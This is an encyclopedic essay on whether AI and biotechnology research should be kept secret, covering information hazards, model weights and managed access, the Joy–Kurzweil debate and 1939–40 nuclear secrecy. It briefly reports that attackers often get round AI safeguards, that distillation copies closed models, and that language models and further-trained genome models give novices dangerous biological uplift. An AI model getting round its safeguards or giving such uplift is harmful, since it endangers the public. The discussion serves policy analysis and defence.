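# Should advanced AI and biotechnology research be kept secret, and who should decide?

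## Forms of secrecy in research

Secrecy in research is the deliberate restriction of who may carry out, read or use scientific work. Researchers ordinarily publish their methods and results so that others can check them and build on them, but scientists and governments have made exceptions for knowledge that could help someone kill a great many people. The first large exception was nuclear physics, from 1939 on. Others have been made in biology, mostly for work on dangerous viruses. More recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have held back some of their systems, and some researchers now want governments to restrict AI research itself. People disagree about whether the reasons for secrecy about bombs and viruses also apply to AI, and about whether scientists, their employers, their funders or the state should have the authority to withhold research.

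Part of the disagreement is about what "keep it secret" means. It can mean that a laboratory never starts a project, or that a company sells millions of people access to an AI model but keeps private the model's weights, the very large file of numbers needed to run it. Different people have the power to impose these two kinds of secrecy, and each kind fails in different ways.

### Dual-use research and information hazards

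Dual-use research has results that can be used for good or for serious harm. For example, a study might identify which mutations allow a virus to escape the antibodies produced by vaccination. A vaccine maker can use the list of mutations to prepare the next vaccine, but someone else can use it to try to make a virus that vaccines do not stop.

Under such a broad definition, a great deal of science is dual-use, and regulators have tried to define a narrower category within it. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, gives the 2012 US definition as life-science research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. This definition depends largely on the words "reasonably expect", which are imprecise. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues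 (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, count such phrasing among the vague standards that US policy has asked people to apply to research. The US government replaced the 2012 policy and its successors in July 2026.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the other basic term, "information hazard", in *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could do harm or enable somebody to do harm. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Dual-use research can create information hazards, but so can everyday facts, such as the date a family will be away, if a burglar learns it. Some dual-use research may carry only a small information hazard, if nobody can use the result without a rare and expensive laboratory.

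Bostrom sorted information hazards into many kinds, three of which are important for secrecy. A data hazard is dangerous specific information, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous because a capable team can work out the details. Once one government demonstrates a working nuclear bomb, for example, every other government knows that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that is already public and so saves an attacker the search. An editor can cut a data hazard out of a paper, but can do little about an idea hazard when the title announces the result. Clumsy secrecy makes attention hazards worse. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

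His paper catalogues these harms, but he explicitly declined to estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. Calling something an information hazard is therefore a reason to consider whether to withhold it. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether the knowledge would help attackers more than defenders, which specialists call the offence-defence balance.

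### Five things that "keeping it secret" can mean

People use the word "secrecy" for at least five arrangements: not doing the work, doing it without publishing, publishing it with parts removed, controlling who can access it, and restricting it by law.

The most thorough form of secrecy is not doing the research, since nobody can leak what nobody has found. The computer scientist Bill Joy called this relinquishment. Any scientist can decline a project, though a colleague may then take it up. A funder can do more, because expensive laboratory work stops when the money stops. The United States Government (2026) took this approach in its policy of 20 July, which ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could, for instance, make a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment and so seriously damage society. Institutions that break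 the rules can lose federal life-science funds for up to five years. But the government only encourages laboratories that take no federal money to follow equivalent procedures, and it does not restrict most purely computational work. It concedes that stopping such research everywhere in the country would need a statute.

Whoever runs a laboratory can choose to do research without publishing it. Companies routinely do this for commercial reasons, using non-disclosure agreements and locked doors, and outsiders cannot tell whether a result was withheld for safety or to keep it from competitors. They may not even know the result exists. But it stays secret only if everyone who has it keeps quiet.

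When researchers publish a paper with parts removed, they decide first what to leave out, and journal editors decide after them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in biology, helped by large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), could perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks with dangerous applications. The researchers published aggregate results without operational detail, arguing that hiding the finding would leave governments unaware of a changing risk. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite, similarly includes measurements but omits ready-made templates for manipulation. In both cases the researchers judged their own work. Governments can influence these decisions indirectly. American funders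 may attach conditions on how a grantee communicates findings, but the July policy's only guidance for journal editors is that they "could consider" a stricter review for the riskiest manuscripts.

Managed access means giving data, methods or a model only to vetted people, under conditions. The holder, whether a database operator, an institute or a company, decides who gets access. Health researchers have a well-tried version in the trusted research environment, a locked computer system that Bloomfield and colleagues would like to extend to data on dangerous viruses. An approved scientist sends her analysis program to run where the records are stored, rather than downloading them, and staff check the output before it leaves. Their proposal sorts biological data into five levels. The lowest, which holds the vast majority of data, has no restrictions, while the highest requires users to be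 screened in advance. Such systems are known to cause delays. Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can take months to rule on requests for human genetic data, and a scientist they refuse has little or no means of appeal.

In AI, managed access usually takes the form of a controlled interface. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this idea structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer lets people use a model's capabilities but keeps the means to enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut a user off. The power to cut a user off separates managed access from publication, because nobody can take back a published paper. Vetting matters most for models trained on DNA or proteins. A chatbot can refuse a request that looks malicious, but a model that completes genetic sequences cannot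 infer its user's intent or refuse a request. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that most of the safety therefore has to come from controls outside the model, such as rules about who gets access.

States have two main legal instruments, which people often confuse. Classification restricts information to people the government has cleared. It binds citizens as well as foreigners, and in the United States it covers some nuclear information from the moment the information exists, whoever produced it, a rule known as "born secret". Export control requires a government licence before goods, software or knowledge may go to foreigners, but the same knowledge can circulate inside the country. Unlike the other four arrangements, both can bind people who have not taken a grant, signed a contract or otherwise agreed to them. Some researchers want a similar power over AI. *Verifying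 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes, among other measures, that high-risk organisations submit their results to an official authority, which would check before publication that the work is not of a restricted kind.

In practice, forms of secrecy overlap. A funder can make redaction a condition of a grant, and a company can refuse to publish its method while selling the product.

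### What there is to withhold

A biologist who works on a pathogen can withhold three main things: the methods she used to make or alter the organism; its sequence, which is the order of letters in its genome and fits in a small computer file; and the physical samples. Withholding the samples does not help much if the sequence is on the internet, because companies make DNA to order, so some of them screen orders for dangerous sequences. A newcomer who has the sequence but not the methods still has to learn a good deal of laboratory craft. Someone who has only the methods may be able to apply them to a different virus.

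AI has more separable parts, and the central one is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model gives good answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

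| What a developer can withhold | What it is | What someone can do with this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and algorithms | The general method of building or training a model | Build a similar model, given data and enough computing power |
| Code | The software that trains or runs the model | Skip much of the engineering work |
| Training data | The text, images or genetic sequences from which the model learns | Train another model, or study what this one learned from |
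| Model weights | The numbers that result from training | Run the model unobserved and alter it, given suitable hardware |
| Use of the model | Answers to requests, through an app or other interface | Get help within the developer's rules, or around them |
| Test results | Findings on what the model can do, including dangerous abilities | Judge the risk, or learn what is possible |

In the most common commercial arrangement, a company keeps a model's weights on its own computers. Customers send requests, and the company runs the model and returns only the answers. Customers therefore can't run the model unobserved or train away its safeguards, but they can still use its capabilities. A customer with a harmful aim can get help if a request passes the filters, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate in getting round safeguards. A competitor who collects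 enough answers can train a second model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. Every customer also learns that a machine can do the task at all, which is another example of Bostrom's idea hazard.

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, is open-weight, which means that its developers published the weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that "open" releases often leave out the training data and the full code. Without these, nobody can rebuild a model from scratch, but the weights are enough to run and retrain it, so the omission hardly limits misuse. It mostly hurts people who want to know how the model came to be as it is. A complete release is possible, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents one with public weights, public code and an identified public source for every training dataset. Even then, not everyone can use the model,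 because running it requires sufficient computers, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) observes.

A developer can also withhold data from the model itself. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and as a result it did poorly on tasks about human viruses. But the sequences were still available elsewhere, so others could add them later. When several of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting such sequences, including variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

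Most items on both lists are information, which can be copied. The exceptions are physical: samples in biology and computing power in AI. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues for attaching controls on advanced AI to computing power because algorithms and data are too easy to copy once they exist.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions make it possible to compare cases that seem as different as a physics paper its author withheld in 1939 and an AI model a company withholds in 2026. They are what exactly was withheld, who decided to withhold it, how long the restriction lasted, and what was lost because of it.

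Any answer to whether research should be kept secret has to specify which part of the research is meant. Keeping an AI model secret, for example, could mean concealing its weights, its use or an unflattering test result. The person with formal authority over secrecy also may not be the one who actually decides. An editor may have the final say on a manuscript, for instance, after a funder has already set the terms of publication.

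How long a restriction lasts depends on how it ends. The holder may lift it on purpose, as in a staged release, where a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups. A thief may end it, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights up to December 2025. Or somebody else may make the same thing and publish it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent tests. On that estimate, a company that guarded its weights perfectly would still have kept the capability to itself for only months.

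The harm that secrecy causes is the hardest to establish, and decision-makers seldom write it down. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure for researchers who want to withhold part of a study. A committee with at least one independent member would assess who could misuse the material and how badly, then record in a public log the kind of material withheld, the members who signed, and when they will review the decision. The log would cover three of the four questions. The committee's form has five compulsory parts, but none covers the harm to people who go without the material. Some of that harm is visible, such as the months a scientist waits for an access committee. Some leaves no record, such as a vaccine that nobody developed because the right person never saw the data, or an error that survived because no outsider could check it.

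## Joy and Kurzweil on giving up dangerous research

In the autumn of 1998 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, ran into the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a technology conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always considered such ideas science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of his next book to read. One passage disturbed him. In it, Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with his bombs, predicted that people would either come to depend on machines too heavily to switch them off or live at the mercy of a small elite that controlled the machines. Joy considered the bombings criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

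In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) proposed that humanity stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge altogether. Kurzweil published a reply that October, and their exchange raised objections that any ban on research still has to answer.

### Joy's argument

Joy argued that the worst weapons of the twentieth century had stayed in the hands of governments because they were so hard to make. A nuclear bomb required raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that other governments guarded closely. Chemical and biological weapons usually took large programmes as well. He thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called GNR, would have no such barriers. (Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its boldest advocates in 2000 expected tiny machines called assemblers that could build almost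 any product.) Individuals and small groups could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", to distinguish it from weapons of mass destruction.

Joy told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that he expected the barriers to fall because all three fields were turning into branches of computing. Biologists still had to do laboratory experiments, but they dreamed of engineering organisms on a computer. As more of the work moved onto computers, it would cost newcomers less to start.

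The second step is that some of the new technologies can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus keeps multiplying after its release, so the harm can grow far beyond the original act. Joy's example from biology was Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a grieving molecular biologist releases a contagious disease he designed. His example from nanotechnology was "gray goo", in which self-copying machines out-compete natural bacteria and reduce all life to dust within days. Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond megalomaniac than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen. Governments had developed the earlier weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, in a series of small advances that each looked sensible.

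Joy then considered defence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration had hoped to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, and Joy quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who dismissed the idea of a nationwide shield as nonsense. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself, much as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He believed that shields against engineered organisms and robots would have similar problems and would come too late anyway. He also considered the suggestion that people should leave Earth, but objected that most would stay behind and that the danger would probably follow the rest. He concluded that the only realistic choice left was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of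 certain kinds of knowledge".

The first step has proved only partly right. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. He was closer to right about biology, since people can now order DNA by mail and language models help novices. But someone with the right sequence and good advice must still grow a living organism, so knowledge alone is not yet enough.

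The step about shields matters most, because if defences work there is much less reason to give up the knowledge. It is also thinly argued, since Joy's two worked examples are a missile system and a machine that did not exist, and he says little about vaccines, drugs or disease surveillance. His later career is also hard to reconcile with it. He told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that his venture-capital firm had raised 200 million dollars for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, and that he wanted to spend it on antiviral drugs, rapid diagnosis and vaccines that manufacturers could produce quickly. He thought these would reduce the risk of a pandemic. That claim is more modest than a perfect shield, and more useful, but it means that partial defence was always an option.

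### Abstention checked by openness

Joy wanted people to refrain from acquiring certain knowledge and everyone else to be able to check that they had refrained, which is nearly the opposite of keeping research secret.

Checking that researchers have given up forbidden work requires telling it apart from permitted work. Joy thought this had been comparatively simple for nuclear research, because military and commercial uses were reasonably separate, atomic tests were hard to hide, and instruments could measure the radioactivity. A government could therefore do its weapons research in a national laboratory such as Los Alamos and keep the results secret for as long as possible. Joy doubted that this would work for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because drug companies and weapon makers would use the same techniques. With so much money at stake, he found it hard to imagine anyone confining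 those techniques to government laboratories.

Under Joy's proposal, inspectors would have to examine companies' computer networks as well as their buildings, on a scale that nobody had attempted. Joy admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy and that firms would want to protect their trade secrets. He suggested giving firms new forms of protection for intellectual property so that they could accept inspection. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report colleagues who broke it, "even at high personal cost".

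This kind of relinquishment is hard to combine with other forms of secrecy, because outsiders cannot distinguish a laboratory that hides dangerous results from one that is breaking the ban. A country that keeps more of its research secret, for whatever reason, can therefore prove less about what it has given up.

Joy did not say which knowledge people should forgo, or who should decide. In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson, he stopped short of proposing a body to govern technology and the spread of ideas. Three years later he told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that the essay would have been less striking if it had contained solutions. He had since written a book manuscript with some solutions, but was holding it back because they did not satisfy him.

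### The biological weapons precedent

Joy pointed to biological weapons as proof that relinquishment was possible. The United States had given them up on its own, which he called "a shining example". By his account, Americans had realised that such weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy to duplicate, so an American programme would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention then wrote the decision into international law.

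The history is less encouraging, because the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give them up, and the convention that forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile them came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the convention and was one of its official custodians, along with the United States and Britain. It then enlarged its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat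 institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

All this was public by 2000, but Joy's essay does not mention it. The omission is odd, since his footnote on the treaties cites a talk by Matthew Meselson, the biologist who led the Sverdlovsk investigation.

The breach damages the precedent because Joy's proposal depended on verification, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. He wanted a system of verification for the new technologies "similar to that for biological weapons", but diplomats were still negotiating an inspection protocol when he wrote, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. (The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which Joy also cites, does have inspectors.) The biological convention also did not limit the pursuit of knowledge in the way he had in mind, because it bans development and production but does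 not expressly ban research.

Commercial demand may be an even more important difference. No company lost a market when Nixon closed the American biological weapons programme, since nobody outside the armed forces wanted the product. Joy himself stressed that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were commercial, which makes the example hard to apply to them.

Part of Joy's case still holds. The United States reasoned that a country should avoid inventing weapons that others could easily copy, and Soviet cheating did not make that reasoning wrong. The United States also still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it had given up less than it might seem. The breach also supports Joy on the need for openness. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans and had assumed they were merely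 hiding their work better. The American renunciation, which nobody could check, had failed to reassure the people who most needed reassurance. Pasechnik was the sort of whistleblower Joy hoped for, but he came forward seventeen years after the convention opened for signature and had to flee his country to do it.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's account of the danger. He wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the technologies impossible. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he rejected Joy's remedy, which he understood as halting whole fields such as nanotechnology.

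Kurzweil argued first that the benefits and dangers of technology are entangled. He quoted Kaczynski, as Joy had, but chose a different passage, in which Kaczynski argued that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, so nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good. Kaczynski wanted to be rid of the whole system. Kurzweil agreed that the parts were inseparable but wanted to keep them, because he thought the benefits much larger than the dangers. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that the search for bioengineered treatments was over because someone might one day misuse the same techniques. He added that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it resulted from a general trend towards making things smaller, which many separate projects were following for their own reasons.

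This is a good argument against banning a field, but a much weaker one against banning a single experiment, because medicine can continue without anyone making a particular virus more contagious. Kurzweil recognized this difference, and his own proposal relies on it.

Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation, and where the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would be the only ones with deadly expertise. The Soviet programme partly supports this. It continued in secret, and the treaty weakened only the countries that obeyed it. But that programme had a superpower's budget and institutes. A small group in hiding has neither, and it also loses the open literature, suppliers and trained colleagues that make research go quickly. Kurzweil's claim that underground development would continue "unimpeded"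 seems too strong for anything that needs expensive equipment or many people, but it may be about right for work that one person can do on an ordinary computer.

Kurzweil also held that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". This applies mainly to those who stop alone, because their rivals take the market. If every country abandoned a profitable technology, each would lose its benefits but none would fall behind the others. Joy had no way of getting every country to stop at once, so the objection counts against him. He later answered that the profits are misleading, telling Reiss that investors kept putting money into genomics, nanotechnology and robotics because they would not have to pay for a catastrophe.

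### Fine-grained relinquishment and the broadcast architecture

Kurzweil thought that relinquishment "at the right level" was part of a responsible answer. In his version, which he called fine-grained, researchers give up narrow kinds of work while the rest of the field continues.

Kurzweil took his examples of research to give up from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed a guideline under which nanotechnologists would not develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. A second rule would ban self-copying devices that carry their own instructions for copying. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had designed a way to comply with such a rule, which he called the broadcast architecture. A living cell contains its own genome, so it can divide wherever it finds food. A device built on Merkle's plan would instead have to get the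 code from a secure central server each time it made a copy, and the server would guard against unwanted copying. A device that escaped from the factory might still do some damage, but it could not multiply without the code.

The design resembles managed access to an AI model and has the same weak points. Someone has to run the server, and anyone who steals the code can build a device that carries its own copy. The design also does nothing to restrain people who never agreed to use it.

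Kurzweil conceded that the broadcast architecture is impossible in existing biology, because organisms carry their own instructions. He hoped that nanotechnology would eventually replace DNA in living things and make the safer design possible there too. Until then, the broadcast architecture, which is the best example of fine-grained relinquishment, does not cover biotechnology, the technology both men expected to become dangerous first.

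Joy wanted to restrict what people find out, but Kurzweil's rules restrict only what they build. Knowing and building are harder to separate in biology than in nanotechnology. An engineer may know how to make a free-living replicator and refrain from making one, but a person who publishes a virus's sequence has given strangers most of the design. Even a narrow rule in biology may therefore have to restrict information, and somebody has to be able to recognise the dangerous information before everyone has it.

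### The computer-virus analogy

Kurzweil also offered computer viruses, which copy themselves, as a test case. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they infected. Programmers instead developed defences, which he compared to an immune system, and these had been largely effective. He put the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers, but did not say how he arrived at the figure.

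Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill anyone, but he thought this made his case stronger. He argued that because the viruses are rarely deadly, more people are willing to write them and society is fairly relaxed about defending against them. He expected fewer people to attack with something that could kill on a large scale, and society to respond far more vigorously.

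The first half of that seems reasonable, but the second half assumes that the vigorous response will arrive in time. A software company can write a correction and send it to millions of machines within days, at almost no cost per copy, while a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Developers then worked faster than anyone had before, but regulators didn't authorise the first fully tested vaccines until that December, when more than a million people had already died.

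Damage from computer viruses and damage from engineered diseases also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Kurzweil compared total harm with total benefit, which makes sense when a victim can restore a wiped computer from a backup. Joy told Reiss in 2003 that only luck had spared the world a virus that erased people's disks. The NotPetya attack came close to that in 2017. It permanently scrambled data at companies in many countries and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate, but most of those companies rebuilt their systems and carried on. So Kurzweil was broadly right about computers, where defences have been good enough despite failing fairly often. But nobody can rebuild a population after an epidemic, and with a pathogen that spreads and kills on a large scale, one failure might be too many. Joy made this point to Walker when he said that the defender against engineered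 disease would need an immune system that could deal with unknown threats as well as known ones.

### Coercion and foresight

Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation (one that favours using technology to overcome the limits of human biology), was less friendly to Joy than Kurzweil was. His *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. Joy had written of what might happen if people could agree "as a species". More answered that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and military power, when governments had failed to stop even the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. Somebody would have to force those who refused, and he wrote that coercion would turn the plan from a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening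 dystopia". He expected authoritarian control that would still fail.

More asserted this last claim and left the argument for another article, but the worry is serious, and it applies to both Joy's and Kurzweil's plans. Joy called for inspectors in private companies and on computer networks throughout the world. Kurzweil wanted ethical guidelines, regulators, and computer-assisted surveillance by law-enforcement agencies, and he noted that intelligence agencies already scanned telephone calls automatically for particular words. Enforcing even a narrow ban can require searching widely, because the forbidden experiment could be taking place in any laboratory.

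Joy came to think, as he told Reiss, that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. He feared a police state that the government would justify as protection from terrorists. If he was right, More had considered only the coercion needed to enforce a treaty and had overlooked the harsher controls that a catastrophe could bring.

More also doubted that everyone would comply. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment succeeding at practically zero, and thought partial relinquishment was worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, together with defences against them. Whether this advice is sound depends on whether their research produces protection sooner than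 weapons, a question Joy had answered too quickly. If attack stays easier than defence, faster research also puts more dangerous knowledge into circulation. More dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, so he passed over the field where the balance between attack and defence was most in doubt.

Michael Dertouzos, of the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that nobody can tell in advance which research to give up. His MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) gives examples of technologies that turned out differently from what their makers had planned. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor among many users. The American defence research agency created the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying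 expensive machines for its contractors. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which their makers had not intended. Radar was developed for war and became essential to air travel. He added that a technology's effects are hard to judge even in hindsight, since people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society on balance.

Dertouzos's examples show that forecasts of a technology's main use are often wrong. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters between the two, Kurzweil replied that this was beside the point. A person does not have to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger if every college laboratory can make self-replicating pathogens. That seems right, and it suggests that relinquishment is easiest to defend when the harm is specific and visible beforehand, whatever else the research may lead to. Dertouzos's objection has more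 force against broad bans, because closing a field gives up benefits that nobody has yet imagined.

Dertouzos advised waiting for evidence before restricting AI research because, he said, the critical technologies for intelligent machines were nowhere on the research horizon. This was itself a forecast, and if people foresee technology as badly as he said, it gave no reason for confidence.

In his reply to Kurzweil, he tried another reassurance. He compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or behead an enemy, and wrote that the ratio of good uses to evil ones stays roughly constant because the ratio of good people to evil people does. Joy could have accepted this and kept his conclusion, because even at a constant ratio, the danger grows with the number of people who are able to do harm. If one person in a million would release a plague given the ability, and only a hundred people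 are able to make one, the chance that any of them would release it is about one in ten thousand. If ten million people are able to, about ten of them would.

### The dispute over scope

Joy first proposed combining abstention with openness, but he moved away from this after 2000. In 2003 he still wanted scientists to police themselves, and told Reiss he was not asking the government to do it. By the following year he was willing to accept secrecy. "Perhaps there would be secrets", he said in a *New York Times Magazine* article summarised in Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT*. He meant that people could not get the genetic code of plague or influenza just by asking for it. Guilds of scientists would have the authority to limit access to dangerous ideas, and companies doing work that their peers considered risky would have to buy insurance against catastrophe. The price of that insurance would discourage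 the riskiest projects without a law against them.

In 2006 he told Huang that scientists who published the sequences of pathogens were doing something "really quite dangerous", and that society could restrict such information without losing much of its ability to innovate. He gave no evidence for the second claim, though the whole case for narrow secrecy depends on it. But he was now talking about withholding particular sequences from the public, and this knowledge already existed.

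This brought Joy close to a position that Kurzweil had described from the start. In his October 2000 reply, Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy had debated the matter in public and in private, and that both believed technology would and should progress and that people should actively address its dangers. If they disagreed, he wrote, it was about the "granularity" of relinquishment, or how broad an area of research to give up. Joy's essay allows this reading, since it refers to "certain kinds of knowledge" and never explicitly calls for an end to genetics or nanotechnology. Kurzweil's examples were narrower and more specific, but they too were things that researchers should agree not to do. In 2005 the two men agreed completely on one case, and wrote a joint newspaper article opposing publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

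## Nuclear physics, 1939 to 1979

Scientists tried to keep nuclear research secret in 1939, when governments took little interest in it. Joy associated nuclear secrecy with government laboratories such as Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, but that laboratory opened four years later. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist of the time, who later said that secrecy "was not started by generals" but by physicists. Fermi held his colleague Leo Szilard mostly responsible.

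### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

Szilard, a Hungarian, had been looking since 1933 for a way to start a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atomic nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They found secrecy alien to science, and they thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the form he then had in mind.

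At the end of 1938 scientists discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons to cause another. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was studying whether this happened. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists might have to stop publishing. He said he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. He sent none in the following weeks, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

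Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia University. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!", but he agreed to hold the Columbia papers back if the majority wanted it. On 31 March Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

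Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the open exchange of results, and he expected to lose credit and funding to rivals who published. He also doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An American press release had misled him into thinking that a group in Washington had already announced the same discovery. Weart thinks the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them, because as far as they knew only two refugees were behind it. Joliot-Curie also thought a bomb was many years away. This was true of the only kind anyone had yet imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium.

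Columbia gave up on secrecy and published too. On 22 April the French reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so their result made a chain reaction look easier to achieve than it was. The report prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Withholding it could not have hidden the idea of a bomb, which *Nuclear Fission* (1986) describes as common knowledge in 1939. But few laboratories could do the measurement, so without the report the German physicists might have had less to show their officials that spring.

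### The voluntary review of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans, who were still neutral, kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors, then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also asked the government's uranium committee to organise secrecy. An admiral at its April meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

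Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged this through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Editors of American journals sent him papers on fission when they were unsure whether to print them. He circulated them to a subcommittee of six, including himself, and told the editors its decisions. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American history of the bomb project, the physicist Henry Smyth stressed that the arrangement was purely voluntary and congratulated the country's scientists on their complete cooperation.

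The most consequential secret was probably Fermi and Anderson's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but complied when their senior colleague George Pegram asked him to. German scientists later did their own experiment, concluded wrongly that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

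Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secret was valuable because the American figure would have corrected a German mistake, and nobody could have counted on the Germans making that mistake. The British, who also lacked the figure, thought carbon an unlikely choice too. The Germans may not have been trying hard enough for the figure to matter. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that perhaps 1,000 people worked on the German project. When the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum.

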